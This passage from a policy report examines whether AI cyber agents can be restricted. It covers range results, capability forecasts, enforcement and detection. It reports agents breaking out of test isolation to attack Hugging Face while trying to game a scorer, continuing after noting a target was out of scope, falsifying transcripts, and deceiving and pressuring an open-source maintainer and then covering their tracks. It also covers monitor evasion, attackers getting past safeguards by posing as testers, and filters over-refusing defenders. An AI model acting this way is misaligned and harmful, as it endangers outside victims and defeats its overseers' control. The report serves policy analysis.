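| Authorisation | Lawful | Unlawful from the first entry | Who owns the target, and whether the owner agreed |
| Effect | Lawful unless something goes badly wrong | Serious only once there is damage or a clear risk of it | The consequences |

The test of function gives the same result for both customers. It is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because Wassenaar covers systems "specially designed" for intrusion, and the developer of a general coding model can say that its model wasn't designed for that. A model specially trained for security work would be easier to bring under the control, even though defenders are more likely to be using it.

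The purpose test was designed for tools with a fairly fixed use. The customer gives a general agent its purpose, often in one sentence, and can change that purpose an hour later. The test still works against people who advertise an agent to criminals.

Authorisation clearly distinguishes the two customers before any damage is done. But somebody has to check a fact about the outside world to confirm it, which raises the question of whether the agent could check this itself.

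### Whether a model can recognise authorised work

Lin and colleagues' trial provided an unplanned comparison of when models refuse offensive work. The university had approved the test, and all the agents were working for the same researchers. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, but ARTEMIS, which ran on the same underlying models, never refused. Since the permission was the same in every case, the models were evidently responding to how the surrounding software presented the work.

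AI models can also mistake attackers for defenders. In a 2025 espionage campaign, the operators got Claude's help by posing as security testers. A human tester who has doubts can phone the client, but a model usually has only what the user has typed, which makes a forged contract hard to tell from a real one.

Safeguards can also block the victims of an attack. Hugging Face wanted to use one of Anthropic's models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Happe and colleagues, the model's safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. Investigating an intrusion involves reading the attacker's code and commands, which must look a lot like an attack to a filter.

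Published refusal rates, such as OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly measure how often models refuse malicious requests. Judging a filter also requires knowing how many honest requests it stops, because honest requests are probably far more common. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious, and that a filter stops 90 of those but also 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would wrongly refuse 495 requests, so about 85 per cent of the requests it refused would come from defenders. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever attackers are a small minority.

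Better training might reduce both kinds of error, but it can't establish who owns a server. Developers can instead vet customers, as the trusted access programmes do. This helps a lot, although a vetted customer may still attack someone else's network.

### Which part of an agent could carry the distinction

An agent consists of a model, the tools it can use, the instructions it receives, and the permissions that limit which systems it can access and what it can do on them. A rule could apply to any of these.

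Separating offence from defence at the level of the model works poorly, because a model with the skills for one also has the skills for the other. Regulators can still sort models by how dangerous they are, as under the access-control position, but such a rule also restricts defenders.

Banning tools would work only slightly better. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the AI-assisted break-ins at Mexican government agencies as a case in which the intruders used publicly available tools. Prohibiting such tools would be pointless and would hurt security testers. A ban on a few features that testers don't need, such as spreading to new organisations or resisting shutdown, could work better. A prosecutor could look for these features in the agent's code and design, much as the German court suggested. However, the ban would miss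 an agent that improvised such behaviour without being designed to.

Instructions are good evidence after an attack. If the logs show that a customer typed the hospital's name, the customer will struggle to claim the attack was an accident. Instructions are much less useful before an attack, because people lie about what they intend to do.

Permissions come closest to the distinction the law already recognises. Before an agent scans or enters anything, a separate program could check the address against a list of systems whose owners have agreed, and block any address not on it. The model wouldn't have to judge anyone's honesty. Website owners already have to prove they control an address to get a security certificate, and operators of hosted agents could require similar proof for each target. The same program could enforce an end date and stop the agent from deleting data.

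Permission lists would need a standard format that covers methods as well as addresses. XBOW had to use language models and manual work to interpret the rules of different HackerOne programmes, because the rules weren't always machine-readable. One programme expelled XBOW's agent for breaking a ban on automatic scanners. The owner had agreed to testing, but not with automatic scanners. Shared systems are also difficult, because a company can't consent on behalf of the cloud provider whose machines it rents, or of the other customers on them.

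The block also has to sit where the agent can't change it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a list of permitted addresses works only if the barrier enforcing it holds.

Permissions also work only when somebody other than the attacker controls them. A company that hosts an agent can prevent it from leaving the customer's network, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware sets the permissions and will presumably allow attacks. The law against unauthorised access still applies in those cases, but nothing in the agent itself will separate attack from defence.

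## Whether today's agents can disrupt infrastructure and stay under control

A barrier around an agent matters only if the agent could do damage and might get past the barrier. Capability and control are separate questions, because an agent might be able to shut down a power station but never do so without an order, or might stray constantly but lack the skill to hurt anybody. Most of the evidence on capability comes from simulated networks, while evidence on control comes mostly from accidents, the best documented of which happened during capability testing.

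### Results on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

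AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is closer to infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the attempt barely tested its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model had completed the attack.

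| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so an attacker willing to spend more would probably do better.

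Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber tests. That is a good reason to doubt Mythos Preview was unique, but it makes its reported abilities more credible, because two companies had built models with them within weeks of each other.

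### What the ranges leave out

AISI's test networks are small and deliberately vulnerable, and the agent starts with access to them. They have no active defenders and lack much of the usual security software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but a small water utility's network may fit that description.

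Without alarms, an attacker can retry after each failure, so an agent that succeeds three times in ten is already useful. On a monitored network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the whole operation.

Other researchers have built ranges that test some of what AISI leaves out. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that agents often missed less obvious ways in and got different results across repeats of the same test. The agents also failed at long sequences of steps after breaking in. When the network had defences, they entered decoy systems and left traces that could alert defenders.

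*RangeFactory* (2026) found a similar weakness on a larger scale. Across 1,148 simulated networks built from 287 attack chains, agents had trouble turning a first foothold into control of further machines. They did better with more information about the task, and larger networks took more resources to attack. But the networks used only publicly known flaws arranged along a single path, so the study did not test agents' ability to find new flaws, where the best models have improved most visibly.

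*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used AI models as defenders as well as attackers. In one exercise on a corporate network of about 20 computers, an attacking agent took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it found, in the better of two sessions. In some tests, AI defenders kept the attacker from all the target data, and one defensive set-up did so at a fraction of the cost of another. One scenario models two critical infrastructure organisations, but the paper measures success by the number of computers taken over, so its scores do not measure whether an attack would interrupt services.

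These results suggest that ordinary defences still work against agents, at least where they are installed. But such results go out of date quickly. AISI said in May that it was building ranges with active defences, but by late November it seems to have published no newer range result for the leading American models. The best evidence about defended networks since then was collected unintentionally at a real company, Hugging Face.

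### How fast the skill is growing

AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long those tasks take a human expert. It estimated that, in its setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend too. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

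The researchers who coined the term HACCA made their forecast before this speed-up was clear. They guessed that an agent able to run a whole campaign by itself might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. As a rough target, they chose an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month, or about 192 working hours. The waiting time is then

months = doubling time × log₂(192 ÷ current task length in hours)

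They did the calculation for software engineering using data from the research non-profit METR, and for cyber tasks using AISI's data. The last two columns below show the same calculation with the later doubling times. AISI worked out the later software doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results.

| Tasks | Starting point | Doublings needed | Original doubling time | Original date | Later doubling time | New date |
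|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 4.9 | 7 months | Late 2028 | 4.2 months | Around August 2027 |
| Cyber | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 7.2 | 8 months | Spring 2030 | 4.7 months | Around spring 2028 |

By the same reasoning, the window moves from 2028–2030 to roughly 2027–2028. The new dates combine starting points for 50 per cent reliability with later doubling times for 80 per cent. This probably doesn't matter much, since AISI's November estimate was the same for both.

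A larger problem is that the tests are too short. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit on text. So nobody can tell from these tasks whether either model could keep working for a week or a month. AISI also has few human timings for the longest tasks, and it warns that its curve isn't a prediction.

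The target is also fairly arbitrary. If a campaign needs six months' worth of skill, the date is about a year later at the faster rate. Reliability matters too, because some steps in an attack allow only one try. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could complete software tasks of more than six hours half the time, but only tasks of 55 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. A HACCA also has to find its own computing power and avoid shutdown for weeks, and AISI's cyber tasks don't measure either ability.

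The original forecast now looks too late for hacking skill, but it may still be about right for a complete HACCA. An agent could disrupt a poorly protected utility well before either date, because it wouldn't need a month-long campaign or its own servers.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known real attack using AI agents is a 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed that November. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It says people stepped in at only a few important decisions. The intruders got into a small number of the targets.

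Outsiders haven't been able to verify most of this. Anthropic named none of the victims and didn't explain how it had calculated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Some security researchers complained that it had published none of the technical traces that companies normally share after an attack, so other defenders couldn't check the account or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its model seeming powerful. Still, a company gains little by inventing a story in which spies misuse its own product, and Anthropic included details that make Claude look less impressive. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, and people had to check its results.

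The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is therefore better read as "most of the routine work" than as a measurement. In one respect, the campaign provides better evidence about deployed agents than any of the laboratory tests, because Claude Code was a commercial product with its ordinary safeguards in place, and the attackers got past them by lying about who they were. But it provides almost no evidence about loss of control, since the agents worked for the people who directed them. It also does not show that the agents could have disrupted anything, because the operators wanted information.

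### Four cases in which agents left their scope

The strongest evidence on control comes from the summer of 2026. In every case below, the testers had removed protections that customers' agents normally have, but the cases differ in how the agents got near real targets.

| Case | Internet access | Safeguards switched off or missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Blocked, but the agents got through | The instructions, action reviews and classifiers used in OpenAI's products, and the monitors that read a model's reasoning |
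| Anthropic's four incidents | Connected by mistake | The cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models |
| AISI's test of seven models, July | Switched on deliberately | The developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests |
| AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, reported in September | None needed, since the targets were simulated | OpenAI's cyber classifiers |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

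OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. OpenAI had given its agents very hard hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. An unreleased research model carried out most of what followed. Its agents reached the internet, ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on a different cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers were unaffected.

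*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them, more than half, joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part.

The agents were trying to cheat on the exercises. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how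 they had found their answers.

This matters for ordinary use because customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. An agent that keeps trying when it should give up is annoying in office work, but dangerous if it is skilled enough at hacking. The agents had at least some information about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that the target was outside the intended scope, but continued anyway. Another hesitated over causing unauthorised harm, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

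OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. One of its teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alarm came only on 19 July, when it began stopping the agents. OpenAI had therefore been unable to keep them within scope for more than a week, but it could still stop them once it knew, because they depended on its hardware.

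The break-in is also evidence about capability. Hugging Face is a real technology company with security staff, and the agents got deep into its systems without anyone directing them. That goes well beyond what the April and May range results could show. But it took hundreds of agents, several days and a great deal of computing power, and a single agent might not have managed it.

A test OpenAI built after the incident suggests that a released product would be less likely to do the same thing. Its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings are plausible, but they come from the company at fault, and it improved the monitors with hindsight.

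Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks may leave a risk when many people use an agent. Suppose that one run in 20 would attack infrastructure without the safeguards and one in 2,000 with them. A developer whose customers started 100,000 comparable tasks would still expect 50 attacks. These rates are invented, and the real number of attacks should be far lower because very few customers set anything comparable to an impossible hacking exercise.

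The outside investigation also has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of the attack, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could redact what they published, though they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. Several proposals for controlling agents, including Nayak and colleagues' test of human control, rely on good records of what an agent did, so those records need to be kept where the agent can't reach them.

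### Anthropic's models and the wrong targets

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ended up running on 15 systems. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

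Anthropic says all four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner. The evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. The incidents are weaker evidence of disobedience than the Hugging Face break-in because, according to their instructions, the models were attacking simulated computers, which was their task.

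The difference would matter little to the victims. A careless employee or a criminal can also give a deployed agent false information about where it is or what it may attack, and these incidents suggest that the agent may not notice. The incidents don't show how often a released model would make this mistake, because Anthropic had removed the safeguards.

Anthropic then searched its records for more cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It was thorough by ordinary standards, but Claude was in effect checking its own work, and the search did not cover tests run by outsiders such as AISI.

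### AISI's two tests

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human and could easily have been different.

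By model, the figures were 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates shouldn't be treated as reliable, because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In addition, a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

AISI's setup also made misbehaviour more likely. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools. As OpenAI points out, the instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several that they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task without going outside it. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't say for certain whether the agents understood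 that the people they were deceiving were real.

The incident therefore shows that a current model can deceive strangers in pursuit of a goal when nobody has told it to, but not how often a customer's agent would do so with the classifiers on and clearer instructions. The agents did not escape, because AISI had given them the internet access they misused. AISI discovered the incident three days after the behaviour began, and only through general security monitoring, then contained it within about an hour.

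Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another testing body disclosed incidents on the same day in August. Some of the attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The problem evidently extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, although "incident" covers everything from cheating on a task to breaking into a company.

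AISI made its second test safer by running GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation, where the agent could attack forbidden targets without reaching anyone real. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says Astra does this more often than previous OpenAI models.

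In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra never went after the planted targets. OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket, a software security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings that OpenAI had included in the longer technical document.

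Both sets of results can be right, because a model may respect one kind of boundary and ignore another. Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap, since if the percentages count completed attacks, a weaker model that tries and fails will look better behaved than a stronger one that succeeds. A simulation with the classifiers switched off can't measure the rate for Astra as customers use it. But the result shows that a perfect score on the developer's own test is not enough to call an agent controlled, and a regulator would want tests that the developer hadn't seen in advance.

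### Why released agents are hard to judge

Developers could answer that all these failures happened without the protections that matter in practice, and that would be mostly fair. It would be wrong to apply AISI's 29.2 per cent, or the share of agents that attacked Hugging Face, to a company that uses Astra to maintain its website.

The protections are also unproven. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, but acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it shows that the model can do so more than that it is inclined to. An agent that had begun to cheat for its own reasons could use the same ability, as could a criminal who had taken over an agent.

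Short tests may miss the worst behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, because a day was too short to test long tasks on a network adequately. The institute concludes that developers should release models in stages, keep monitoring them and repeatedly renew each agent's authorisation. This advice seems right, but it works only while the developer hosts the model.

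### No confirmed disruption of infrastructure

None of these incidents interrupted power, water, fuel, hospital or financial services, and as of early December 2026 there seems to be no confirmed public case of an AI agent doing so. The 2025 espionage campaign and the later break-ins at government agencies in Mexico and Taiwan were aimed at stealing information. Hugging Face lost control of servers and some private data, but OpenAI didn't mention any interruption to Hugging Face's service in its account.

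The closest thing to a disruption happened inside OpenAI on 4 July, a week before the break-in, when heavy use by its agents knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the agents meant to break it. The outage mattered little outside the company, but an agent exploring an old industrial network could cause a similar failure with worse results. The plant's operator could also shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did with its pipeline.

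Today's best agents can probably disrupt a small, badly protected infrastructure operator if someone directs them to. They have completed an attack exercise on a simulated industrial network and broken into a real, well-staffed technology company. It is unknown whether they could cause a lasting outage on a well-defended power grid, because no published test has tried this with defenders present and grid engineers can often restore service by hand.

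The public record could also be incomplete. Governments rarely admit to sabotage, and a utility may not want to publicise an intrusion. The utility also might not know whether an agent or a person attacked it, because both can use the same tools, and the records that would show which it was are usually on the attacker's machines or the AI developer's servers.

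## Whether a restriction could be enforced, and what a delay would buy

The records that show what happened in an attack usually belong to the suspect, so a regulator investigating the attack would have the same problem as the utility that suffered it. How much this matters depends on whether the rule restricts developing a dangerous model, releasing it, giving people access to it, or using it to attack.

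| What the rule restricts | Who has to comply | What an inspector could observe | What could happen to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The few companies and states that can train the best models, and anyone who retrains a published one | Chip purchases, data centres and very large training runs, but not small retraining runs | A fine or an order to stop, if the developer is within a government's reach |
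| Release | Developers, and anyone else who holds a copy | The published model itself | A fine or exclusion from a market, though the copies stay in circulation |
| Access | Companies that host models | Customer records, logs, and the model's answers to test requests | A fine for the company, a closed account for the customer |
| Use | Anyone who runs an agent | Damage and traces on victims' networks, plus the host's logs if a company hosts the model | Prosecution of people whom police can identify and arrest, or sanctions against a state |

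A breach of a release rule is the easiest to prove, since anyone can download the model and test it, but also the hardest to put right. It may also be unclear whom to punish. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers a language model called LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted its parameters for anyone to download. A release rule therefore has to cover both what developers choose to publish and how well they guard their models.

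### Why software is harder to inspect than warheads or chemicals

A nuclear warhead contains uranium or plutonium, which few plants can produce and which gives off radiation. Chemical weapons need factories and storage tanks. Inspectors can count these things, seal them and come back a year later to count again. A large AI model fits on a portable drive, and its owner can copy it in hours, so inspectors can learn little about how many copies exist from the number they find.

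For the same reason, nobody can prove that they have given up an agent. Inspectors can watch a state burn its nerve gas, but if they watch it delete an agent, they cannot know whether it kept another copy.

An owner can defeat testing by showing inspectors a weakened version of the system or adding the offensive tools after they leave. Governments would also refuse to show foreign inspectors their secret exploits.

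### What an inspector could watch instead

Inspectors would do better to watch the physical and commercial activity around the software.

Training the best models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Governments can track the chips and require developers to report very large training runs. But the size of a run shows only that somebody is building a capable model. Once such a model is public, anyone can train it further for hacking with a tiny fraction of the computing power, far below any reporting threshold.

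Attackers who lack their own processors have to rent them. A cloud company knows who pays the bill and how much computing the customer uses, and it can cut the customer off. It doesn't normally look at what the customer is running, and running one copy of a model looks much like any other business use. Laws could require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, which would catch careless criminals but probably not those who use a front company.

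Published models are the easiest to inspect, and testers can sometimes test them before release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the deadline that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had set for publishing Kimi K3's parameters. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits. The institutes had no power to delay the release, but their assessment shows that a government can have evidence about an open-weight model, even a foreign one, before it is too late to act.

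In extortion cases, investigators can trace the ransom payment. After Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, the FBI traced the payment and seized bitcoin worth roughly half that amount. Spies and saboteurs don't ask for money, and an escaped agent may not either. In those cases, investigators depend on the traces the agent leaves on its victims' networks.

### Detecting an agent on a network

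Security software mostly works by comparing activity with known attacks or flagging behaviour that is unusual for the network. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect both methods to work less well against offensive cyber agents, because an agent can write different code for each victim. In 2025 Google documented malware designed to have a language model rewrite its whole code every hour. Offensive agents can also blend in with the AI agents that companies now use to run their networks.

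Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six basic questions that current detection systems are poorly equipped to answer:

1. Is an agent or a person directing the activity?
2. Is the agent staying within its authorised boundaries?
3. Is its behaviour malicious?
4. What methods, models and other components is the attacker using?
5. Is this one incident or part of a larger campaign?
6. Who is responsible, and on whose authority is the agent acting?

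The wording of a ban determines which of these questions an investigator must answer. To prove that somebody broke a ban on autonomous agents, the investigator must answer the first, whether software or a person chose the commands, as well as the last. A rule against disabling hospitals applies in either case, so the investigator can skip the first question. This makes rules based on damage easier to enforce than rules based on autonomy.

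AI companies can sometimes see attack activity that victims can't. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude. But attackers have begun to divide their work between models from different companies, as in the Mexican break-ins, so each company sees only part of the attack. If attackers use only open-weight models on their own machines, no AI company can see any of their activity.

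Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose remedies that are mostly at an early stage. Researchers would build decoy systems that attract agents and record what they do, and AI tools to sort the growing number of alerts. AI companies would report suspicious agents in a common format to an international exchange. Agents that deal with infrastructure operators would carry an identifier that the operator could verify. Criminals won't attach an honest identifier, but if all legitimate agents had one, an operator could treat any agent without one as a suspect.

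Even imperfect detection would be worthwhile. Suppose an agent needs 20 attempts to get through a network. If each attempt carries a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the agent has a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of finishing unnoticed. At 5 per cent per attempt, that falls to 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling that leads to a similar conclusion.

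### Attribution, and attacks that nobody ordered

After an attack is detected, investigators still have to attribute it, which means tracing it from the machine it came from to the person who ran it, and from that person to any government behind it. They compare the code, the servers and the attackers' habits with earlier cases, and intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages that they won't publish. This is slow, and the US and British governments did not publicly blame Russia for the June 2017 NotPetya attack until February 2018. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained features imitating North Korean code, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers.

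Using agents removes some of the usual clues to who carried out an attack. Human hackers reuse code and have favourite methods, but an agent may vary both, and code written by a popular model could have come from any of its users.

Escaped agents are also hard to trace by motive. Investigators normally ask who benefits from an attack, but nobody benefited from the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face knew about the attack at least three days before OpenAI, which was operating the agents, did. OpenAI had the logs to connect its agents to the intrusion, and it published what it found. If it had kept poor logs or stayed silent, the case might have gone unsolved.

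Uncertainty about whether an attack was deliberate would be dangerous between rival states. A government that had ordered an attack could claim that its agent had malfunctioned, and one whose agent really had malfunctioned might not be believed. A hotline would let a government explain what had happened, but not prove it. Holding states responsible for their agents regardless of intent would remove the advantage of lying about an accident, but the victim would still have to find out whose agent it was.

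The link between agents and their owners can be weak even when the owners aren't trying to hide. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. A misconfigured database then exposed 1.5 million tokens that agents used to prove their identity. Anyone who copied a token could presumably have posed as someone else's agent, so the agent identifiers for infrastructure would need much better protection.

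### A company within a government's reach

A company is the easiest violator to deal with. It has an address, employees and customers, and it needs data centres that a government can find. California can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is trivial for a developer that spends billions on computing. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be a serious penalty. An order to stop is stronger still, and the American directive of June 2026 took Anthropic's two models offline almost at once.

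It is hard to detect when a company has broken the rule. OpenAI overlooked warning signs in its own systems for weeks, and an inspector who read only the company's reports would have learned even less. Enforcing a rule for companies requires secure logs and compulsory incident reports. California's law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may help enforcement more than the fines do, because employees see work that outsiders never see.

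Whether a restriction could be enforced depends on where the company is. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, can build complete working exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The research was published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can repeat the tests because the model is public.

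American pressure did not prevent the release. In January 2025, the US government had put Z.ai on its export blacklist, which restricts the company's access to American technology. Z.ai had also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which did not commit it to any particular limit. Even a treaty containing the Call's cyber example might not have covered GLM-5.3, since no published test shows that the model can disrupt critical infrastructure. Only the Chinese government could reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A release ban that did not include China would mainly change which country's models attackers download.

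### A criminal group with its own copy

Criminals will ignore any rule about agents, so enforcement falls to the police, who can seize criminals' servers and arrest gang members who travel abroad. In February 2024, police from ten countries took over the website and servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit was back online within a week. In May 2024, American prosecutors named its alleged leader, a Russian citizen, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

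How easily the group can be detected depends partly on where it got its AI model. If it stole a model that a company hosts, it needs powerful processors to run it, and the developer may discover the theft and tell cloud companies what to look for. If it uses an open-weight model, there is no theft to investigate, and the group can rent ordinary computing power while posing as a normal business.

Price won't prevent AI-enabled cyber offence either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's 32-step company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of these models, but at $1.19 an attempt a criminal can afford to fail many times, at least on networks where nobody is watching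 for failed attacks.

A restriction can therefore affect criminals mainly by determining how good a model they can get, and when. It has to apply to developers because it can't be enforced against the people who download their models.

### A state acting in secret

A ban on possessing offensive agents would be close to unverifiable. A state can run one inside a military building that no inspector may enter. It can also adapt a commercial model or download an open one, so it doesn't need an unusual training run that satellites or chip records might reveal.

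A ban on agents that spread by themselves would be somewhat easier to verify, though only after somebody had used one. An agent that spreads leaves traces in several countries, and their investigators can compare what they find. Stuxnet was discovered only after it had reached computers outside Natanz.

The penalties are also weak. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia over NotPetya and other operations in 2018, and charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. Neither step compensated the victims or brought the officers to trial. States that wanted a stronger rule could agree in advance on what each would do after an attack, so that a violator couldn't count on them to hesitate.

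Armed forces have reasons both to want these agents and to fear them. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) assume that agents will soon be part of daily offensive and defensive operations. They work at the US Army's Cyber Institute but write in a personal capacity, and they don't want to give up the advantages of the technology. They also warn of a "control deficit", meaning that agents' capabilities are growing faster than the means of managing them. A military that shares this worry may test its agents and build in a reliable stop without foreign inspection, so that they don't attack its own side, but it has much less reason to keep a promise not to build them.

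### How long the head start lasts

If a rule can't permanently keep dangerous skills from criminals, its value is the time it gives defenders. That time is currently the lag between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones. AISI estimates the lag by finding an older hosted model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model, then comparing their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
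|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's separate hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 32-step network | Just under 7 |
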